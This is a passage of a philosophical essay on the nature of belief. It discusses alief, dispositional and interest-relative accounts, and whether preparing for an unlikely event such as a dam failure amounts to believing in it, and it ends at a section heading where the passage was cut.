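The philosopher Tamar Gendler would still say that Daniel believes in equal respect. She uses the word *alief* for an automatic response that, unlike a belief, does not respond to evidence. On this account, Daniel also has an alief that makes him defer to well-dressed people.

An example of Hume's, which Van Leeuwen discusses in another connection, shows the idea's appeal. A man hangs at a great height in a metal cage. He knows that the cage will hold, but he trembles, and he may cling to the bars even though this makes him no safer. It seems much better to say that he believes he is safe but has a contrary reaction than to say that he only half believes it, especially if he would happily bet on his safety.

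Daniel is not much like the man in the cage, because his attitudes don't divide neatly into egalitarian judgements and biased snap reactions. Some of his bias shows in whose approval he cares about and whose opinions he takes seriously, and he sometimes spontaneously respects a poor stranger. Alief is a good explanation of a brief reaction that someone would disown at once, but a weaker one of a tendency that affects most of a person's dealings with others.

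Gendler and Schwitzgebel disagree less than their rival verdicts suggest, because both want philosophers to pay attention to how Daniel behaves. Schwitzgebel doesn't object in principle to using a new word to do this, but he guesses that philosophers are more likely to change their habits if the word "belief" itself covers behaviour.

### Can behaviour define belief?

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each raised much the same problem for defining belief by behaviour alone. Suppose that believing it will rain is being disposed to take an umbrella. Not everyone minds getting wet, so the definition has to say that believers will take one if they want to stay dry and believe that it will help. The definition of one belief then mentions a desire and another belief. The desire can't be defined by behaviour alone either, because what people do to stay dry depends on whether they believe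 it will rain, so the definitions are circular.

One reply is to accept the circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls philosophers who do this liberal dispositionalists. They are willing to mention other mental states when they describe the dispositions that make up a belief. In Tumulty's example, someone who believes that there is chocolate cake on the kitchen table is disposed to come to the kitchen if they want some. This description is informative about the belief even though it mentions a desire. It is less useful to a philosopher who wants to show that mental states are nothing more than physical ones, because it explains one mental state partly by another.

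A more ambitious reply defines beliefs and desires together, using a method of Ramsey's that David Lewis developed. The first step is to list everything people ordinarily assume about how perception leads to belief and how beliefs and desires combine to produce action, and the second is to replace each mental word with a placeholder. The result might begin, "There are states X and Y such that seeing dark clouds tends to cause X, and X and Y together tend to make people pick up umbrellas." If the list is long enough, whatever states fit it are the belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry. This removes the circularity, because the definition contains no mental words.

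Chisholm's objection defeats only a definition that matches one belief with one kind of behaviour, not one that considers a person's beliefs and desires as a whole. Even then, more than one combination of beliefs and desires may fit what the person does.

### Actors and stoics

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued against the view that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways. He imagined a community of super-stoics, who feel pain as sharply as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or groan. A perfect actor, by contrast, shows every sign of pain while feeling none. Similar cases arise for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. The opposite case would be a police informer who lacks this belief but passes for years as the Muscovite's fellow dissident.

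The usual reply is that people can have a disposition without showing it. Tumulty, for example, would normally tell a friend what she believes if asked, and she keeps that disposition even when she stays quiet about the friend's surprise party. The Muscovite would speak up if it became safe, and the informer would stop pretending if the police stopped paying. Peirce's point about improbable circumstances supports this reply, because the informer and a real dissident can differ in what they would do in circumstances that never arise.

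Suppose that the Muscovite had suppressed even the disposition to speak, so that he would never say or do anything about the purges under any government. On a purely behavioural account, he would no longer believe that they are wrong. A liberal dispositionalist, who also counts dispositions to think and feel, can say that he still believes it, because he is disposed to say so silently to himself and to feel disapproval.

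It can be hard to tell whether someone is holding a disposition back or has lost it. After forty years of silence, the Muscovite himself might not know which he had done. Tumulty treats such people as in-between cases.

The perfect actor is less of a problem for a dispositional account of belief than for one of pain. Someone who shows every sign of pain but feels nothing is not in pain. But if someone would act on a claim in every possible situation, privately draws conclusions from it, and would be astonished to learn that it was false, it is hard to see what more they would need to believe it. The encyclopedia describes Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is going on inside his head. A representationalist would disagree if it turned out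 that he had no inner representation of the rule.

### Acting on what one does not believe

People also act on claims they don't believe. A builder drawing up the year's budget may assume that materials will be expensive while suspecting there will be bargains. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance in a context. The builder takes high prices as given when budgeting, but not in casual conversation. People can also believe something without accepting it. In another of Bratman's examples, someone believes a ladder is stable but doesn't take this for granted until they check, because so much depends on it. An observer who saw only the budget and the checking could easily misjudge what each person believed.

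Peirce himself made a distinction of this kind in 1898. He said belief has no place in science, because scientists only add well-supported propositions to the list of premises they propose to use, and gladly drop any that prove false. L. Jonathan Cohen went further and separated belief from action altogether. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, whether or not one is willing to act or reason accordingly. By that definition, Daniel is a believer without qualification.

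David Velleman argued that imagination motivates people in the same way as belief. For example, a child who imagines being an elephant does what would satisfy her wishes if she were one. He concluded that belief must differ from imagination in how the mind regulates it. The mind adjusts beliefs, but not daydreams, in ways designed to get at the truth.

Van Leeuwen replies that imagining something has the same effects as believing it only in special settings. For example, Josh's uncle owned two houses, a large one on the beach and a small one inland in an area with a rat problem, and has left one of them to Josh. If Josh gets the beach house, he may vividly imagine living in the inland one, but he will look for a surfboard and not an exterminator. If he gets the inland house, he will look for an exterminator instead, however much he daydreams about the beach.

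Van Leeuwen's own account comes from a childhood game. He and his friend Chris were pretending to be heroes in a magical kingdom. Van Leeuwen was stabbing at imaginary monsters with a stick when Chris called out that he was stuck in the mud. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. When Chris said he was really stuck, Van Leeuwen ignored the monsters and went to pull him out. Then they went back to the game.

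The imagined monsters guided what he did only while he believed that he was playing. His beliefs about the mud and about Chris could guide him the whole time, and one belief got him to leave the game while another let him return to it. Van Leeuwen argues that people must have some attitudes that can guide them in any setting, and that these are beliefs. If people act on what they imagine only in certain settings, something in their minds has to represent which setting they are in. If they could use that representation only in certain settings too, they would need another to know when to use it, and so on without end.

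Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich offer a different explanation, in which imagination never guides action directly. They hold that people who are pretending act on beliefs about what would happen if the story were true, together with a desire to behave in a similar way. Van Leeuwen objects that he could use a pen to pretend to shoot a professor over a bad grade. Their account would require him to believe that he would, or might, shoot a professor who gave him a bad grade, which he has never believed.

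If Van Leeuwen is right, belief and imagination affect action differently, but the difference shows only over a range of situations. During the game, a believer would also have stabbed at the monster. Beliefs also need not guide every decision, as Bratman's ladder example illustrates. People have them available in every setting, but can set them aside when a mistake would have very serious consequences.

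### Which dispositions count

A single act is poor evidence of belief, and belief cannot consist in a single act, since the builder and the boy with the stick both act on things they don't believe. A whole pattern of action does much better. It distinguishes the builder, who assumes high prices only when budgeting, from someone who really expects them.

But even a whole pattern of action may not distinguish belief from hope. Peirce thought it can be rational to act on a proposition one doesn't believe but hopes is true. Hookway doubts that a mere hope that Christ is the son of God could sustain a Christian life, but a hope might well sustain something smaller. A mother whose son went missing years ago might keep his room ready and a light on in the porch, either because she believes he will come back or because she can't bear to stop hoping. Her actions could be the same in both cases, but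 what she expects when the phone rings, and how surprised she would be to see him, would differ.

The defensible version of the idea is therefore the liberal one, on which believing something is a broad pattern of acting, thinking and feeling as though it were true. Some philosophers, such as Cohen, would count only the feeling of conviction as belief. But that would make Daniel's treatment of low-paid workers irrelevant to what he believes about them, and his grandmother and the custodians have some reason to think it is relevant.

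On the liberal version, Ines's move uphill is only part of the pattern. She also expects the dam to hold, and she would be more surprised by a flood than by coming home to a dry house. Those dispositions count against saying that she believes the dam will fail, however much she prepares for it.

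## Accounts on which stakes can remove a belief

Bratman thought that someone could believe a ladder was stable and still check it because so much depended on it. Other philosophers would say that while so much depends on the ladder, this person doesn't believe it is stable. They are confident that it is, but not confident enough for what they are about to do. On these interest-relative accounts of belief, whether someone believes a proposition can depend on the decisions or questions they face.

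### Confident enough for the decision

The simplest interest-relative account still treats belief as high credence, but the credence required depends on the decision. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) argue against this account and attribute versions of it to Dorit Ganson, to Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, and to Weatherson (2005). Ganson held that believing p outright requires being willing to act as if p in all or most circumstances, and that people whose credence is too low for this in some circumstance do not believe p there. Fantl and McGrath wrote that a person believes p when their credence is high enough for p to be their motivating reason for every relevant action. On Weatherson's account, Sam stopped believing that he would get across the board once there was a chasm beneath it.

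Suppose Noor has a credence of 0.98 that the museum opens on Mondays. Someone offers her a bet that wins 1 unit of utility if it does and loses L if it doesn't. The expected utility of taking the bet is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × L, which is above zero only when L is below 49. If L is 10, the expected utility is 0.78 and she takes the bet. Taking the Monday opening as given would not change her preference, so she counts as believing that the museum opens on Mondays. If L is 100, the expected utility is −1.02 and she declines. But if she took the Monday opening as given, she would expect to gain 1 and would accept, so she no longer counts as believing it, although her credence is still 0.98. If the other person withdraws the offer, she counts as believing it again.

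Friedman (2026), in *how do interests matter?*, sets out the general rule, which comes from Weatherson. Suppose a risky option does better than a safe one by G if p is true and worse by L if p is false. The risk is worth taking only if

Pr(p)/(1 − Pr(p)) > L/G.

For Noor the left-hand side is 0.98/0.02, or 49. Only the ratio of L to G matters, so a bet on which she could win 0.01 units or lose 1 unit would also remove her belief, even though very little is at stake. Raising the prize can restore the belief. If L stays at 100 but she could win 3, the ratio is about 33 and she takes the bet.

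### Why stakes might matter

Philosophers came to this account largely by thinking about knowledge. In an example from Ross and Schroeder, Hannah tells Sarah that she has put three sandwiches in the fridge, with peanut butter on the left, tuna in the middle and almond butter on the right. Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter, and Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. In a second version, the sandwich is for Sarah's nephew Algernon, and peanut butter would kill him. He would slightly prefer almond butter to tuna, but Sarah can't tell the two nut butters apart by looking, so she gives him the tuna.

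Sarah seems to know which sandwich is almond butter when Almira visits but not when Algernon does. Her evidence is the same both times, and Algernon's allergy is no reason to change her credence about where Hannah put the sandwiches. The interest-relative account explains how her knowledge could still change. Knowing something requires believing it, and on this account, believing it requires enough credence for the decision at hand. Hannah's word gives Sarah enough credence to feed Almira but not to feed Algernon.

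The same reasoning has odd results when the danger is removed. Suppose Sarah is eating alone, has no allergies, and likes almond butter best, then tuna, then peanut butter. If her credence that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter is 0.98, she should take it only if her preference for almond butter over tuna is more than 1/49 as strong as her preference for tuna over peanut butter. As she tires of almond butter, the safe tuna will eventually become the better choice. On the simple account, she then stops believing that the almond butter sandwich is on the right. As Ross and Schroeder point out, it is very hard to accept that a change in her tastes could by itself amount to a change in her beliefs about the fridge.

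The account also ascribes too many beliefs when nothing depends on the answer. One of their examples is the claim that Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. Taking either this claim or its negation as given would not change any decision most people face, so on the simple account they believe both, however low their credence in either.

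Weatherson had foreseen this problem, so his 2005 account implied that a believer's credence must also be above 0.5. But the account still counts too many things as beliefs. Ross and Schroeder imagine that Flip knows an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads, and considers the next one that a Lithuanian xylophonist will toss. Nothing Flip cares about depends on the toss, so the account implies that Flip believes the penny will land heads. On this account, Gala could even believe three things that can't all be true: that the number of hairs in the left half of Dalí's moustache is not divisible by three, that the number in the right half is not either, and that at least one of the two numbers is. She can reasonably have a credence above 0.5 in each.

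### Taking something as given

Weatherson has since given up this account, partly because of these criticisms. On his present view, belief depends on which propositions a person starts from when deciding. Sully and Mack choose the same bet, but Sully considers only whether the Red Sox will win this year and takes it for granted that they won in 2004. Mack also considers the possibility that they didn't win in 2004.

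Weatherson says that a person takes p as given when they judge one option at least as good as another whatever happens, and p is true in every possibility they consider. He uses this to state a principle he calls Given, on which someone believes p only if there is some possible decision in which they are disposed to take p as given. The decision need not be likely or even realistic. Still, Given handles idle propositions better than the 0.5 requirement did. Suppose someone has a credence of 2/3 that the next roll of a die will be 4 or less, and nothing they care about depends on it. On the 2005 account, they believe this. According to Weatherson, there is no decision in which they would ignore the possibility of a 5 or a 6, so under Given they don't believe it.

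Given can't be the whole account, because people will often take something as given in one decision but not in another. Weatherson's examples involve the Battle of Agincourt, which took place in 1415. Blaise has read this in a reliable history book. A supernatural visitor offers him a bet. If the battle was in 1415, an infant will enjoy one second of pure joy, and if it wasn't, all of humanity will go to The Bad Place for ever. Blaise accepts. Erwin is offered the same bet and declines because the battle might not have been in 1415. He would rely on the date in a pub quiz, so he satisfies Given. But if he believed it while considering the bet, and wanted what was best for everyone, he would be turning down what he believed to be a free gain. Weatherson finds nothing incoherent in declining, and concludes that Erwin does not believe at that moment that the battle was in 1415.

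Weatherson's second principle, Relevant Conditional Questions, accounts for this. If someone believes p, for any question they are currently interested in, they are disposed to answer it the same way whether or not they are asked to assume p. Answering the same way means giving the same answer for the same reasons, except that p may be one of the reasons when they aren't asked to assume it. When Erwin is asked how many full centuries have passed since Agincourt, he thinks of 1415 and says six. When he is asked how many have passed if the battle was in 1415, he says six for the same reason. But he says no when asked whether to take the bet, and yes when asked whether to take it if the battle was in 1415.

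The principle covers only questions that currently interest the person. If it covered every possible question, hardly anyone would ever have believed that Agincourt was in 1415, because almost everyone would give different answers to Erwin's two questions about the bet. Weatherson thinks that, roughly, anyone who satisfies both principles believes p.

### Losing a belief when there is little to lose

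Weatherson's main example, in *Interests* (2024), involves a $50 prize rather than a disaster. A player called Anisa sees two sentences on a board, one in red and one in blue. She picks a colour, says whether that sentence is true, and wins if she is right. The red sentence is that two plus two equals four, and the blue one is that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Anisa has read the same book as Blaise. She reasons that the blue sentence will pay just as well as the red one, says the blue one is true, and wins.

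Weatherson thinks her choice was irrational because she took a risk with nothing to gain. If her credence in the date was 0.9999, choosing blue was worth 0.9999 × $50, or $49.995, while choosing red was worth $50, assuming she was certain of the arithmetic and the rules. In Friedman's rule, L is $50 and G is zero, so blue would be as good as red only if she were certain of the date.

Anisa still believes the date, because she takes it as given when she chooses. According to Weatherson, this belief is irrational, and she would have lost it if she had played rationally. But if she had chosen red, an observer could not have told from that choice alone whether she had lost the belief. She might have thought that blue was slightly riskier, or she might have been certain of both sentences and picked red on a whim.

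Ties are a problem for the 2005 account. In another of Weatherson's examples, David is choosing between two equally convenient cans of chickpeas. Suppose each has a 0.001 chance of being past its date, and a can is worth 1 if it is in date and 0 if it isn't, so each has an expected value of 0.999. If David takes it as given that the first can is in date, its value rises to 1 and he should prefer it. Because this changes his preferences, the 2005 account implies that he does not believe the first can is in date. By the same argument, he does not believe the second can is in date either.

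Weatherson replies that David is asking which can to take, not which has the higher expected utility. He can answer that question by taking either one. If he did ask which can had the higher expected utility, he would no longer count as believing that the first was in date. Weatherson admits that this is somewhat surprising, and losing the belief does seem too large a consequence of a simple calculation.

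Even a credence of 1 may also not be enough for belief in some cases. In *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, Weatherson (2016) describes a game in which two players each play a green or a red card. Each gets $1 unless both play red, in which case they get nothing. Both are rational, and each knows that the other is. Let x be the probability that a player will choose green, which is the same for both because they face the same problem. Green guarantees $1, and red has an expected value of x dollars. If x were below 1, a rational player would definitely choose green, so x would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore x must be 1.

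But Weatherson argues that nobody can know that a player will choose green. If the players could work out that each would choose green, they would see that red paid just as well, and their rationality would no longer be a reason to predict green. If people should not believe what they know they don't know, a person can have a credence of 1 in a proposition without believing it. Unlike Williamson's coin example, this game needs no infinite sequence, but it does assume that there is only one reasonable credence to have about what each player will do. Weatherson thinks the argument works without this assumption.

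Questions can also remove a belief when nothing is at stake. Suppose that the day after reading her book, Anisa wonders how likely the book is to be right about Agincourt. It would be cheating to reason that the book gives 1415, that the battle was in 1415, and that the book is therefore right. Weatherson says she can't properly start from the date in this inquiry, so she doesn't know it while she is asking the question. Friedman points out that this differs from the bets. Wondering whether a bank will be open tomorrow does not stop someone from knowing that it will be, unless they stand to lose something by being wrong. In Anisa's case, the question alone removes the knowledge, whatever she stands to gain or lose.

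Friedman also doubts that Weatherson has a clear way of telling which cases involve a loss of knowledge. In an example of Jessica Brown's, a surgeon has prepared carefully to remove a patient's left kidney, but checks the chart before operating. Weatherson agrees with Brown that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. He compares the surgeon to a court that sets aside some known facts, since people can sensibly choose not to rely on everything they know. In another case, a man will lose his house if he doesn't deposit a cheque by Monday, and he queues at the bank on Friday rather than rely on its opening on Saturday. But he supposedly doesn't know that it will be open on Saturday. Both people take a precaution against a disaster they think unlikely, so it is hard to see why we should draw different conclusions about what they know.

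### Stubbie's beliefs

If a person stops relying on a proposition when the stakes rise, either the higher stakes are part of what makes it true that they no longer believe it, or the stakes have merely caused them to change their mind. Weatherson explores the difference with a character called Stubbie, who uses the same street directory for hiking as he does for driving, even though it leaves out many trails and has almost no information about the terrain. He also takes ordinary facts for granted however much depends on them. Weatherson thinks that Stubbie is irrationally stubborn but really does believe what he relies on. So higher stakes remove a belief only from people who respond to them, as most people do.

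In a second version, Stubbie faces the game with the two coloured sentences and a prize of $50,000. The shock makes him reconsider, and he now thinks only that Agincourt was probably in 1415. Weatherson says the stakes caused Stubbie's belief to change but are not part of what his belief consists in. A loud noise might have had the same effect.

Weatherson rejects applying this description to everyone, though he is much less confident of this than of most of his other claims. He argues that ordinary people, unlike Stubbie, switch back easily when the decision has passed, switch at predictable points and feel little when they do. He thinks these differences are enough to say that their change in interests is itself a change in belief.

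But the differences could equally show that ordinary people have a stable belief and know when not to use it. A driver who stops at a red light and sets off again when it turns green hasn't given up the journey. If people predictably go back to relying on a proposition without any new evidence, something must have stayed the same in the meantime. An unchanged credence might be enough to explain this, but so might an unchanged belief.

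### A belief that the stakes override

Ross and Schroeder defend the second explanation. On their reasoning disposition account, believing p involves an automatic but defeasible disposition to treat p as true in reasoning. Someone treats p as true when they evaluate their options by the same procedure they would use if supposing that p. Noticing how bad it would be to be wrong, for example, can override this disposition.

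Their main example concerns Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop at the right station, in which case he will pay a $5 fine. He would therefore expect to spend $4.50 by taking the cheaper train, so he takes the express. He ignores the possibility that the fare has gone up, that the train is running late or that someone will mug him on the way. If he considered everything that might happen, the shop would close before he decided.

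People can't always stop to consider whether it is safe to ignore a possibility, because they would have to ignore some possibilities in that reasoning too. So they need to treat some uncertain propositions as true automatically. But if nothing could override this disposition, Sarah would give Algernon the sandwich on the right.

Renzo could also have allowed for a 0.0001 chance that the ticket scanner would reject his ticket and he would have to buy another. The cheaper train would then cost $4.5002 on average and the express $3.0003, so he would still take the express. He would choose as if he were certain that the scanner would accept his ticket, without treating this as true in his reasoning. His credence and his choice are the same whether he allows for the chance of rejection or ignores it. Ross and Schroeder take this to show that having enough credence to act as if p is not the same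 as being disposed to reason from p.

Ross and Schroeder also argue that the simple account cannot explain why false beliefs are mistakes. Fantl and McGrath had raised this objection against the fixed threshold, because someone like Lottie, who merely thinks a false proposition very probable, can fairly say that they took no stand on it. Ross and Schroeder add that the person could say the same if the threshold depended on the decisions they faced. If belief is a disposition to treat p as true, the mistake is easier to explain, because the person was prepared to reason about a situation that was not the actual one. Weatherson accepts the objection to his earlier account and gives a similar explanation on his new one, that someone who takes a false proposition as given leaves out the possibility that actually obtains.

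The two sides disagree about whether beliefs should survive a change in stakes. Suppose Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but would not bet her life on it to win a penny. On the simple account, she stops believing it as soon as someone offers her this bet. Ross and Schroeder find this implausible. In their view, a fully rational person does not change their beliefs just because their preferences have changed, unless those preferences are evidence about the matter. It also takes less effort to keep a belief and override it when necessary than to drop it and form it again. So Stella can keep believing that steel is stronger while declining to rely on it.

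Weatherson replies that this makes Stella's reasoning very strange. On this view, she believes that steel is stronger and that, if it is, taking the bet will gain her a penny and cost her nothing. She would like the penny, yet she turns the bet down. Either she fails to draw the obvious conclusion, or she draws it and refuses anyway. Weatherson thinks it more plausible that she has lost the belief that steel is stronger.

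Chamari, another of Weatherson's characters, shows the awkwardness more clearly. She says that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415 but declines Blaise's bet as too risky. When asked why, she ends up saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been.

Ross and Schroeder can reply that Stella fails to draw the conclusion for a good reason, since the danger has overridden her disposition to reason from the strength of steel. Suppose that, as she considers the bet, her daughter asks whether to build a toy bridge out of steel or Styrofoam. Stella would immediately say steel. It seems natural to say that she believes steel is stronger throughout, and uses the belief to help her daughter but not to decide about the bet. Weatherson could say that her advice relies only on a very high probability that steel is stronger, but her reasoning appears simpler than that. The toy bridge case therefore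 favours Ross and Schroeder, although Chamari's awkward remark favours Weatherson.

Their disagreement about belief need not extend to knowledge. Ross and Schroeder accept for the sake of argument that Sarah no longer knows which sandwich is almond butter when Algernon visits. They explain this by distinguishing having a belief from actively holding it in mind. Sarah would not be justified in actively believing something she could not safely rely on, even if she still has the belief without holding it in mind.

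### Belief as what is normally good enough

Sarah Moss compares full belief to loose speech. People say that it is three o'clock when it is two minutes past, which is usually acceptable, but not for someone whose train leaves at 3:01. On Moss's account, saying that someone fully believes p is similarly a loose way of saying that they are certain of it, and is acceptable when their credence is close enough to certainty for the purposes at hand. This helps explain why people hesitate over cases such as Stella's. She is certain, loosely speaking, that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but when she is offered a bet on her life, people have reason to use "certain" strictly.

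Some philosophers prefer to keep the standard for belief fixed and say that unusual decisions call for something stronger than belief. Suppose an insurer offers a car owner five years' cover against theft for $10. The owner believes that nobody will steal the car, and therefore that keeping the $10 would be better, but buying the insurance is still rational. If the car is worth $5000 and only money matters, a credence in theft above 0.002 is enough to justify buying it. On this view, belief is the weakest attitude that normally makes it reasonable to take a proposition for granted when deciding what to do. Suspecting is weaker than believing, and being sure is stronger. When the possible loss is unusually large compared with the possible gain, the person has to be sure of the proposition, or even absolutely certain, for it to be reasonable to take it for granted.

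The car owner therefore still believes that nobody will steal the car but is not sure enough to go without insurance. When L is 100, Noor can still believe that the museum opens on Mondays. This avoids a difficulty for the simple interest-relative account, similar to the one MacFarlane raised about the Berlin underground. If people had to use their credences and preferences to keep track of what to believe, they could use those directly to decide what to do.

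### Why stakes don't create belief

These philosophers disagree about whether Noor loses her belief when L reaches 100, but none of them holds that high stakes can make someone believe a proposition they think is probably false.

Without its requirement that credence be above 0.5, the simple account would imply that a large prize can create a belief. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in p and is offered a bet that wins 10 if p is true and loses 1 if it is false. The bet has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, so they accept it, as they would if they took p as given. If this were the only decision that mattered to them, they would count as believing p. Weatherson introduced the requirement to deal with idle propositions, but it also prevents large prizes from creating beliefs. For the same reason, Ines, who prepares for a flood at a credence of 0.1, does not count as believing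 that there will be one.

His present account gives a better reason for the same conclusion. The person takes the bet because the prize is ten times the possible loss. If they took p as given, they would accept the bet because it was sure to win, so they don't answer the two questions in the same way. They also consider the possibility that p is false. In Ross and Schroeder's terms, they act as if p without treating p as true, just as Renzo could take the express while allowing for the possibility that the scanner would reject his ticket.

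Ross and Schroeder also hold that it is rational to believe a proposition only if the evidence significantly favours it over its negation. On their account, belief is a shortcut in reasoning, and people who routinely treated improbable things as true would usually reason badly.

None of this rules out beliefs formed through fear. Someone with a lot to lose might become so frightened of a flood that they stopped considering that the dam might hold, and based every plan on its failing. On Ross and Schroeder's account, this person could well believe that the dam will fail, even if irrationally. But as with Stubbie and the $50,000 prize, the stakes would have caused the belief by changing how the person reasons. Someone with just as much to lose who prepared for a flood, but still planned for the dam to hold, would not have this belief.

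## Whether preparing for an unlikely event is believing in it

Ines gives the dam a 0.1 chance of failing and moves uphill anyway. On the agentic notion of belief, that makes her someone who believes it will fail. The interest-relative accounts disagree, but philosophers designed those mainly to explain how people lose beliefs. A defender of the agentic notion can argue for it directly:

1. People ascribe beliefs in order to explain and predict what others do.
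2. The prospect of the dam's failing explains what Ines does, because she has built her plans around it.
3. Anyone whose conduct a prospect explains in this way believes in that prospect.

If all three are true, Ines believes in the dam's failing, however unlikely she thinks it is.

### What belief ascriptions are for

People ascribe beliefs to explain action, as in Westra's example of Sally and her marble. In *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, Pettit (1998) treats action as the first mark of belief. He holds that anyone who believes p, in however rich a sense, is disposed to act as if p were true.

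But believing p must involve more than acting as if p were true. Pettit points out that everyone behaves as if every mathematical truth were true, so if that were enough for belief, everyone would believe all of mathematics. He describes two richer kinds of belief. People who believe p in the judgmental sense are also disposed to assent to it, and people who believe it in the practical sense are also disposed to reason in ways that fit it. Ines would not assent to "the dam will fail", so she does not believe it in the judgmental sense.

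People also use each other's beliefs to learn about the world, so an ascription that explains Ines's move can still mislead others about the dam. Suppose her neighbour Tomas would lose 50 units of utility in a flood and 20 by moving. He thinks Ines is well informed about the dam, and someone tells him she believes it will fail. He would probably start packing. But if he shared her actual credence of 0.1, his expected loss from staying would be only 5, so he should stay.

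A belief's usual cause matters too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theorists who define belief by its causal role include the evidence that typically produces it as well as the actions it leads to. Ines has no evidence that the dam will probably fail. Some neighbours share her credence but stay put, and she differs from them only in how much she would lose.

Even if we ascribed beliefs only to explain action, Ines's move would be only one of the actions to explain. Pettit describes a refinement by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which an agent believes whatever is true in all the possible worlds where her behaviour as a whole would best satisfy her desires. Ines moves uphill, but she also turns down a ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the dam fails. If the dam fails, she should have bought the ticket, and if it holds, she moved for nothing, so both choices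 turn out best in no possible world. The method can describe Ines only if it allows for degrees of confidence, as Pettit says it must, and it then describes her as 0.1 confident of a flood.

### A rival explanation of the same move

We can explain Ines's move by saying that she thinks the dam might fail and that this would be terrible, without ascribing to her the belief that it will fail. This explanation also predicts her behaviour better. Someone certain that the dam would fail would move whenever the loss was greater than 20, the cost of moving. At a credence of 0.1, Ines moves only if the loss is greater than 200. If the loss were between 20 and 200, an observer who thought she believed the dam would fail would wrongly expect her to move.

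A defender of the agentic notion could say that if Ines's loss fell to 100, she would stop believing that the dam will fail, and the stakes claim allows this. But an observer would then have to predict her action from her credence and her stakes before knowing which belief to ascribe. The ascription would add nothing to the prediction, which is awkward for an argument that starts from the idea that ascriptions help predict action.

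The idea that Ines has organised her plans around a flood has a better defence. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, discusses homeowners who have agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder. People advise them to make all their other decisions about the renovation as if it will cost $110,000. They can do this without changing their minds about the cost. In decision-theoretic terms, they could keep a high credence in the lower price and give a cost overrun a very low utility.

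Pettit gives two reasons for preferring the "as if" advice. People can follow it without knowing decision theory or their own probabilities and utilities, which they usually don't know. It also gives them a stable basis for planning, so someone who has adopted the assumption keeps budgeting for $110,000 even if the price of a material falls one morning.

Ines might have adopted an assumption of this kind. Suppose that while she is packing, an engineer's report lowers her credence that the dam will fail to 0.015, and two days later a storm raises it to 0.03. Moving is worth it only if her credence is above 0.02. If she recalculated every day, she would unpack after the report and pack again after the storm, but if she has resolved to plan as if the dam will fail, she keeps packing. An observer who knew about her resolution would then predict her behaviour better than one who knew only her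 credence and her stakes.

The prospect of a flood can explain Ines's conduct in a way that her credence and stakes alone do not, but it doesn't follow that she believes there will be a flood. In Pettit's account, a homeowner who takes this precaution puts their actual belief "offline" and acts as if they had a different one. Bratman would call this acceptance.

### A practical sense of "believing in"

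The argument concludes that Ines believes *in* the dam's failing, and a defender could say that this differs from believing *that* it will fail. Salamon (2024) argues in *Believing In* that the two states are distinct. She once helped run a test session in which volunteers were asked to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". At the time she thought they had misunderstood what beliefs were. She now thinks they were reporting something else that is just as useful.

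For Salamon, to believe in something is roughly to expect good returns from investing resources in it, or to invest one's own resources in keeping with it. She compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect, and believing in something to backing a Kickstarter project, where the backing helps make the project happen.

People can believe in a project in this sense without being confident that it will succeed. Bob may invest deeply in a new bakery and stick with it through considerable hardship, "even though he won't be too surprised if it fails". Salamon says we often care more about how committed Bob is than about his odds. She might believe in finishing a difficult email in three hours while predicting that it will take longer, because the target stops her from wasting several minutes on one sentence. Believing in something and predicting it are both premises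 for action, so knowing either helps to predict what someone will do.

Salamon's sense of "believing in" fits Ines badly, even though it seems to be what the agentic notion needs, a kind of belief that shows in conduct and doesn't require high confidence. In this sense, Ines believes in moving, or perhaps in being prepared. She isn't backing the dam's failure, which she would hate and can't influence. Salamon's advice that, other things being equal, people should prefer to believe in good things is sensible for a project like a bakery, but it doesn't apply to whether a dam will fail.

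Salamon's example about atoms comes closer. She suggests, less confidently than with her other examples, that "I believe in atoms" may mean "I'm invested in acting and reasoning in a manner premised on atoms being real". Believing in atoms in this sense doesn't require wanting them to exist or helping them exist. Someone could similarly say that Ines has invested in acting on a premise about the dam, but "the dam may well fail" describes that premise at least as accurately as "the dam will fail".

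"I believe in global warming" is a similar case. In an online discussion of such phrases, one commenter suggested it means that people should take global warming seriously when planning for the future. The speaker might think warming is very likely and will have mild effects, or that it is unlikely but would have terrible ones. The commenter worried that people would confuse this with the ordinary sense of "believe". Another replied that "I worry about global warming" would express the thought better, since people can worry about risks they consider far less than 50% likely, and act on them. A third said they didn't believe they would crash their car that day, but would still wear a seat belt.

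Most drivers put on a seat belt without believing that they will crash, so preparing for an event is not enough for believing in it. A defender of the agentic notion can reply that drivers plan almost everything else around arriving safely, whereas Ines has changed where she lives. But the size of her preparations reflects how much she could lose and the lack of an easier way to avoid the loss. If she could protect herself from a flood as easily as drivers put on a seat belt, she would do that and stay at home.

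*little echo*, a short online reply to Salamon, agrees that people use "belief" for two separate things. It also quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." The rule adds that anyone who needs a good thing to happen should use a plan. Ines's move can be described in those terms as a good plan for someone who believes the dam will probably hold.

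The danger exists now, whether or not the dam ever fails, and Ines is sure of it, so she believes in the danger in the most ordinary sense. "She believes in the dam's failing" probably sounds plausible largely because it is so close to this true and less surprising claim.

### When any credence is enough

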